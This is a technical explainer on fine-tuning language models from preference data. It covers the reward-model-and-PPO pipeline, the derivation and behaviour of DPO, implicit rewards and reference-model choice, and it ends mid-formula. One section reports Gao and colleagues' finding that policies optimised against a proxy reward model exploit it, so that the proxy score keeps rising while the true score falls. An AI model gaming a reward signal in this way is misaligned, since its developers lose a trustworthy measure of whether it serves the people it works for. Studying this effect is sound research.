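# Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Chain of Hindsight (CoH) for fine-tuning language models on preferences

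## How does the classic pipeline of reward model and reinforcement learning work?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Chain of Hindsight (CoH) are two methods for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which answers are better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, Stanford, 2023) derives a training loss that works directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, Berkeley, 2023) writes the judgements into the training text. Some writers wrongly expand DPO as "Direct Policy Optimization".

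DPO and CoH were both intended as simpler replacements for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-stage procedure that had become the usual way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. DPO also takes its vocabulary and central formula from RLHF. The best-known early product of RLHF is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that training stage by stage.

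### Probabilities of whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer then follows from the chain rule, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, take as the core of language modelling:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

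Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ its number of tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the answer's tokens before that position. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the answer has probability 0.18. The probability of a long answer is very small (200 tokens at 0.9 each give less than one in a billion), so the formulas below use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

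The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). For most purposes, we can think of the policy as the language model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

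Pretraining shapes that distribution to match text from the internet. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The model has to learn the second goal from human judgements, which are usually collected as preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer, $y_w$, for "winner") and one as worse (the rejected answer, $y_l$, for "loser"). People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves.

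OpenAI collected its pairs by showing labellers between four and nine answers to a prompt and asking for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so many pairs contradict one another, and any model trained on them has to tolerate these contradictions.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model further on demonstrations of good answers. The model learns to predict each answer token by token, much as in pretraining but on far less text. The loss covers only the tokens of the answer, and the prompt serves as context. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and compiled roughly 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations.

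In that stage, performance on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained the model for 16 passes because the further training improved human ratings of its answers. So even this early in the pipeline, how well the model predicted the demonstrators' exact tokens was a poor guide to how much people liked its output.

SFT also makes no use of bad answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on positively rated text may not learn to identify and correct errors. The classic pipeline therefore uses the SFT model as a starting point. One copy becomes the policy, which is trained further, and another is frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

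### The reward model

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a score.

Nobody has told the labellers what a score of 3.7 means, and the data contain only comparisons. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

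$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. The assumption is convenient but fairly strong, because it places every answer on one scale and so cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

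Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the recorded preferences come out as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$$

$\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $r_\phi$ for the score it gives, $\Delta_\phi$ for the chosen answer's lead in score over the rejected one, $D$ for the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that dataset. A pair's loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points below. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

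Only differences enter the loss, so adding 100 to every answer's score for a given prompt changes nothing. OpenAI fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. (This freedom looks like a technicality, but the derivation of DPO depends on it.)

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a test that split the labellers into groups, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of labellers who were not in the training data 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

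### Reinforcement learning against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to produce answers that score highly. The classic pipeline does this with a restraint attached:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

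Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The first term is the average score of the answers the policy generates to prompts from the dataset, again written $D$. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's. It is the log of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, averaged over the policy's own answers and then over the prompts. It is 0 when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the KL divergence relative to the score, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

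Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained on answers like those the SFT model produces, so its scores are less reliable for answers that differ from those. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because generating an answer involves picking discrete tokens, and no gradient passes from the score back through those picks. Hence reinforcement learning, and in most early work one algorithm in particular, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In outline, a PPO step for a language model goes like this:

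1. The current policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. At every token, the training program also subtracts beta times the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of that token.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing that estimate with what the answer actually earned gives the "advantage": how much better or worse things went than expected.
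4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. PPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, so that one batch cannot move the policy far.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch of responses, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the frozen reference model throughout training.

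OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model scored the answers. The results made the pipeline famous. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Performance on some public benchmarks fell, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the updates. Current textbooks still describe the same stages, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that production teams rarely run them only once and instead keep refreshing the preference data and the reward models.

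### What makes it expensive

The most visible drawback of PPO is how much memory it needs. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four models as the minimum: the policy and the value model, which are trained, and the reward model and the reference model, which stay frozen. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, including gradients and the optimizer's records, and 2 bytes for a frozen one. At 7 billion parameters each, the four models would need about 252 gigabytes before processing any text, compared with 112 for SFT alone. One way to reduce this, described in *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), is to load the SFT model once and represent the other three as small sets of add-on weights.

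The value model is also the part that practitioners have since been quickest to drop. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, instead samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with their average. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this saves close to half the run's memory. Part of the 2023 case against reinforcement learning has therefore weakened, independently of DPO and CoH.

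GRPO still has to generate text during training. SFT can process all the tokens of a known answer in parallel, but a new answer is generated one token at a time, and PPO needs new answers at every step. *OPPO* (2025) describes runs of hundreds of such steps, each with rounds of generation, scoring and training. Answers also differ in length, so a few long ones can delay a whole batch.

Someone also has to choose beta, the clipping band and the learning rates of two networks that train together, and bad choices can ruin a training run. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* traces instability in PPO to large swings in the average and range of the reward model's scores, and describes rescaling the scores with a moving average and moving standard deviation as a remedy.

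The last problem, which more computing power does not fix, is that the score is only a stand-in for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by replacing human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose "gold" score served as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on them, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve $d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

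Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. The KL penalty just made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and their synthetic judge gave perfectly consistent labels, which people do not. Still, the result suggests that beta limits exploitation of the score by limiting movement in general, and does not steer the policy towards answers people would prefer.

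DPO keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and the objective above, whose optimum has an exact formula, but removes the separate reward model, the value model and the sampling loop. CoH removes those three parts too, along with the reference model and its KL penalty. It uses ordinary next-token training on texts where feedback labels such as "Good:" mark the quality of each answer.

### A toy case

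A case small enough to work out by hand makes the objective easier to see. Take one prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 |

The reference model produces the best answer least often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a labeller prefers A to B is $\sigma(2-1) = 0.73$, and the chance that A beats C is $\sigma(2-0) = 0.88$. The chance that B beats C is also 0.73, since the gap in reward is again 1. If A wins 73 out of 100 comparisons with B, a reward model trained on those comparisons will learn a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or very nearly 1. It can recover only the differences between rewards, because rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would produce exactly the same data as 2, 1 and 0.

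Now compare three policies under the objective, with the true rewards in place of a learned score:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, beta = 1 | Objective, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 (reference) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4, 0.45, 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

The policy that always answers A earns the most reward, but at beta = 1 the penalty makes it worse than not training, and the moderate shift scores highest. At beta = 0.1, always answering A scores highest by a wide margin. None of the three is the best possible policy at either setting.

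## How does DPO do without a reward model?

The best possible policy in the toy case comes from a formula that predates DPO. The formula turns a reward into the policy that maximises the classic objective. Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse, to turn a policy into the reward for which that policy would be the best. A language model's own probabilities can therefore replace a reward model's scores, and the loss that trains a reward model becomes a loss that trains the policy.

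### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$. (With only one prompt in play, the formulas can be shorter, with $\pi(y)$ for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$.) The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, and so is the expected reward, so both fit under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

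Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. The obstacle is that these products do not add up to 1 over all answers, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum, known as the partition function $Z(x)$, solves this:

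$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for this prompt is

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So the best policy is $\pi^*$, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

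In words, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by reward. If one answer is better than another by one point of reward, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at a beta of 1 and about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1. For the toy case, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the arithmetic is short:

| Beta | Reweighted A, B, C | Sum $Z$ | Best policy for A, B, C | Objective |
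|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54, 0.82, 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.33, 0.49, 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.48, 1.36, 0.30 | 3.14 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 10.92, 3.69, 0.30 | 14.91 | 0.73, 0.25, 0.02 | 1.35 |

At a beta of 1, the optimal policy scores only slightly higher than the moderate shift from the previous section, which scored 1.12. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy answers A 99.99% of the time, so the policy that always answers A was very close to optimal.

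At a beta of 2, the optimal policy still produces B more often than A, although labellers prefer A. This is a property of the classic objective. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the optimal policy's log-odds between two answers as the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by beta. When the reference model favours the worse answer, the optimal policy does too if that preference is strong enough or beta is large enough. For A and B, this happens above a beta of about 1.09.

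$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, so it is easy to compute by hand when there are only three. But a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, which is why the formula had been hard to use in practice.

### From the formula to a loss

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

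$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there, but it now stands in a term of its own that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

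This equation links the labellers' choices directly to the best policy, with no reward in it. The remaining step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and choose its weights so that the recorded preferences come out as likely as possible. With the prompt back in the notation, and $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ as shorthand for the log ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, that yields the DPO loss:

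$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss from the classic pipeline, with the score replaced by beta times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Suppose the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the reference model gives it −122, while the rejected answer gets −131 from the policy and −130 from the reference model. The log ratios are 2 and −1. With a beta of 0.1, the difference inside $\sigma$ is 0.3, and the loss for this pair is 0.55. Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every pair has a loss of 0.69.

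Both answers already exist as text, so the model can compute their probabilities without generating anything, and it can be trained with ordinary backpropagation. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

The loss has no separate KL term. Instead, beta appears inside $\sigma$, where it sets how far the log ratios must move to account for a preference of a given strength. At a beta of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires the two log ratios to differ by 10. Spread over a long answer, this is a small change per token. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and supplies the whole change, each token's log probability rises by an average of 0.05, which raises its probability by about 5%.

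Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings of several answers, using the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners use this version far less.

### The toy case from preferences alone

The table above started from the true rewards, which nobody has in practice. DPO reaches the same policies from comparisons, without using rewards in the calculation. Suppose again that A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, and that B wins as many against C. As with a reward model, the loss on each set of comparisons is lowest when the difference inside $\sigma$ is very nearly 1. At a beta of 1, the odds of A against B must therefore grow by a factor of 2.7, from 0.4 under the reference model to 1.09, and the odds of B against C must grow by the same factor, from 1.67 to 4.53. The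 only probabilities for A, B and C that meet both conditions and add up to 1 are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. At a beta of 0.5, the log-odds must change by twice as much, which gives 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02.

The minimum is not a loss of zero. For A and B it is about 0.58 per comparison, because 27 labels in 100 go the other way. If the policy moved further towards A, its loss on those 27 would rise by more than its loss on the other 73 fell. The labellers' disagreements are thus what holds the policy in place. (If all 100 labels favoured A, no finite difference would minimise the loss.)

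### The implicit reward

The quantity that stands in for the score is the implicit reward, which is beta times the log ratio:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, \rho_\theta(x,y)$$

DPO does fit a reward model, and the policy is that reward model. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert remarks that people often miss this point and think DPO only trains a policy.

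The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so an improbable answer can still have a high reward. At a given beta, an answer that went from 0.001 to 0.01 has a much higher implicit reward than one that went from 0.5 to 0.6, though the policy produces it sixty times less often. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an extreme case in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of routes through a graph, in which the chosen route visited every point once and returned to its start (a Hamiltonian cycle) and the rejected one did not. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, but when asked to write routes, the same model produced no correct ones. Good ranking by the implicit reward is therefore weak evidence that the model will give good answers.

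Swapping a free-standing score for a log ratio might seem to limit which preferences DPO can learn. The main theoretical result in the DPO paper, Theorem 1, rules this out under certain conditions. It begins with a definition: two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Two facts make the definition useful:

- Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since only differences count.
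- They also have the same best policy. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the extra reward multiplies every answer's weight by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ and multiplies $Z(x)$ by the same amount.

So we can pick any one reward function from a group of equivalent ones without losing anything. By Theorem 1, every such group contains a member of the form $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, provided that beta is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. This is because subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the group leaves a reward of this form, where $\pi$ is the best policy for the original reward. Rafailov and colleagues add that the group has only one such member. If it had two, their policies would differ by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, for every answer, and since both policies' probabilities add up to 1, that factor must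 be 1.

In the toy case with a beta of 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the same implicit rewards. OpenAI had to set the zero point of its reward model by hand, but in DPO the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 sets it. This zero point differs from prompt to prompt, so comparing implicit rewards across prompts is not meaningful.

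Rafailov and colleagues use the same algebra to explain some of PPO's instability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward does not change which policy is best, but without the subtraction, the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning can vary widely. PPO's value model has to learn a substitute for that term, which can be hard. DPO's implicit reward already has the term subtracted.

### What Theorem 1 leaves open

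The theorem about which rewards a policy can express assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A neural network can't represent every distribution, because even with billions of weights, it has far fewer weights than there are possible combinations of prompt and answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what happens when the network can't express the true reward. DPO then finds the closest reward function that the network can express, where "closest" gives more weight to answers that the dataset compares more often. The resulting policy therefore depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the dataset, and it can differ from the policy that the classic pipeline would find.

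The solution that a training run reaches can also differ from the best one. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes this distinction for a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training. In that setting, learning a reward and learning a policy are equivalent when both problems are solved exactly and over matching sets of rewards and policies, but approximate training runs may give different results.

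Theorem 1 also doesn't establish how well a reward learned from a limited number of pairs generalizes to new answers. Razin and colleagues tested this by training conventional, explicit reward models and implicit ones from the same six starting models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The explicit models tended to rank new answers more accurately, especially when the test answers were paraphrases or translations. On mathematics and code, which were not in the training data, the implicit models did about as well or better. Their explanation for the explicit models' advantage is that an explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, while the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward for one wording can therefore leave it unchanged, or even lower it,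 for another wording with the same meaning.

That finding casts some doubt on the idea that DPO gets the same reward model without training it separately. The two kinds of reward model can express the same preferences in theory, but in practice they learn different things from the same data.

### What a run needs

A DPO run needs a dataset of preference pairs, a starting model, a frozen reference model and a value for beta. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source program, gives a minimal example of a pair: the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen continuation and "green" as the rejected one. A training step goes like this:

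1. The program takes a batch of pairs from the dataset.
2. The policy reads each prompt with each of its two answers, and the program adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. The program does the same with the reference model, or looks up values that it stored earlier.
4. It subtracts the reference model's figures from the policy's, takes the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, multiplies by beta and computes the loss.
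5. An ordinary gradient step updates the policy.

Steps 3 and 4 take only a few lines of code. By the byte counts in the previous section, a policy with 7 billion parameters and its frozen reference model need about 126 gigabytes, half as much as PPO's four models. The reference model takes up only 14 of those gigabytes. Because it never changes and the answers are known in advance, its log-probabilities can be computed once before training, and the model can then be removed from memory. Lambert puts the saving at about 50% of peak memory. By the byte counts alone, it would be closer to 11%, so the saving probably depends heavily on the set-up.

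DPO needs an unusually low learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues raised it gradually to one in a million over the first 150 steps, with 64 pairs per batch. Hugging Face uses the same figure as its default for DPO, compared with 50 in a million for its general training program. Thinking Machines, a company that runs a fine-tuning service, recommends between one and ten in a million. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about the autumn to work out the right data and settings, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta made the method popular.

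The usual starting value for beta is 0.1, although Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation. They did little tuning and presented that as an advantage of DPO, but later work found that beta matters. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied beta for two 7-billion-parameter models. Lower values generally improved the results until the constraint became too weak. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the Mistral 7B-based model's score rose from 12.36 to 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to general instructions.

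During training, Hugging Face's program records the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. These figures show whether the policy is learning to rank the pairs. The graph experiment suggests that engineers still have to sample answers from the model to find out whether its answers have improved.

### Choosing the reference model

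In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt, and people compare them. In practice, most developers want to reuse a public dataset, whose answers came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise using the SFT model that generated those answers as both the reference model and the starting point for the policy.

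This happens because the KL penalty in the classic objective is an average over the answers that the policy itself produces, while the DPO loss contains the log ratio only for answers in the dataset. Suppose the toy dataset had only comparisons between B and C. The loss at a beta of 1 would then fix the odds of B over C at 4.53 but would not constrain the probability of A. A policy with probabilities of 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14 for A, B and C would have practically the same loss as one with 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, even though the second has moved much further from the reference model. If the dataset's answers come from a model very unlike the reference model, the pairs do not directly constrain most of what the policy would write, and the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalise.

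Sometimes the model that wrote the answers is unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues met this problem with a public dataset from Anthropic, which contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of answers from a large language model that they could not identify. They took Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on the chosen answers alone:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w) \sim D}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

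The resulting model served as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO training. This brings the reference model closer to the unknown author of the preference data, though only to that author's preferred answers. Thinking Machines similarly recommends starting with a light round of SFT if the model does not already write in the style of the preference data.

How closely the data must match the model is less settled than it was. Lambert describes a shift in practice. Work around Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, indicated that at least some of the answers should come from the model being trained. In 2025, two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, were trained on chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. This follows the Delta Learning hypothesis that the difference in quality between the two answers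 matters more than where they came from. Since both approaches produced useful models, a close match looks like a sensible default but not a strict requirement.

The reference model also need not be the starting model, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the SFT model as the normal choice. In the Mistral experiments, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports a further rise from 16.25 to 20.25 with a stronger reference model already trained on preferences. A Llama 3 reference model, which was incompatible with the policy, gave worse results. *Pre-DPO* (2025) proposes training the policy once, using the result as the reference model, and then training the original policy again from the beginning. It argues that the reference model in effect sets the weight of each pair, and that a model that has already seen the preferences sets better weights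 than one that has not.

That weighting can cause a problem when the reference model wrongly favours the rejected answer in a pair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the reference model keeps training stable but can weaken the training signal on such a pair before the policy has learned to favour the chosen answer. ORPO and SimPO, two methods that came after DPO, drop the reference model and so lose the direct link to the classic objective.

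## What does DPO training do to the probabilities of the two answers?

DPO training often leaves the chosen answer less likely than at the start, even though each update pushes that answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, which can widen while both ratios fall.

### The gradient, term by term

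Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single pair, that direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Inside the square brackets, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the direction in which SFT on the chosen answer would move the weights. The other term is the corresponding direction for the rejected answer, with a minus sign. A DPO update therefore combines SFT on the chosen answer with reversed SFT on the rejected answer.

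The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong order under the implicit reward. Before training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher, the weight is 0.88, and if it is 2 points lower, the weight is 0.12, so wrongly ranked pairs get the most weight. At a beta of 0.1, the chosen answer's log ratio has to be 20 higher than the rejected answer's before the weight drops to 0.12, so the weight falls slowly. The reference model affects only this weight, not the direction in the brackets.

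Rafailov and colleagues tried training without DPO's weight. They raised the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one at full strength for every pair, a method known as unlikelihood training. When asked to summarise a forum post about a girlfriend, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" almost to the end. They attribute this to lowering the rejected answer's probability without constraint. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so making the rejected answer even less likely always improves the training objective. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap grows, which prevents the most severe effects, but the weight never reaches zero.

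### Only the gap counts

With a beta of 0.1, a policy with log ratios of 2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one has a gap of 5 and a loss of 0.47. A second policy with log ratios of −5 and −15 has a gap of 10 and a loss of 0.31. The second policy has the lower loss, although it makes the chosen answer about 150 times less likely than the reference model does.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls during training. The logarithm makes this easier. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that changes to the rejected answer have a disproportionate effect on the loss. For example, lowering the rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 0.69, while raising the chosen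 answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 widens it by only 0.02.

An obvious remedy is to add a term that depends on the chosen answer alone. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the SFT loss, averaged over the answer's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. They tested it on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and each training pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell, and the trained model solved 61.8% of the test problems. With the extra term, the log-probability rose, and the model solved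 73.1%. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%. It also made the incorrect solutions more probable, by almost as much as the correct ones, so training against the rejected answer was useful too.

The added term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar setting, in which the model repeatedly generates new pairs and trains on them. In the third round, the term kept the average log-probability of the chosen answers higher (−126, versus −166 without it), but the model trained with it solved fewer problems. In the same paper, the term helped when the SFT model was substantially underfitted, meaning that it had not yet learned its demonstrations well.

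DPO-Positive, which came out in 2024 with a family of models called Smaug, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model. In the shorthand of the previous section, its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

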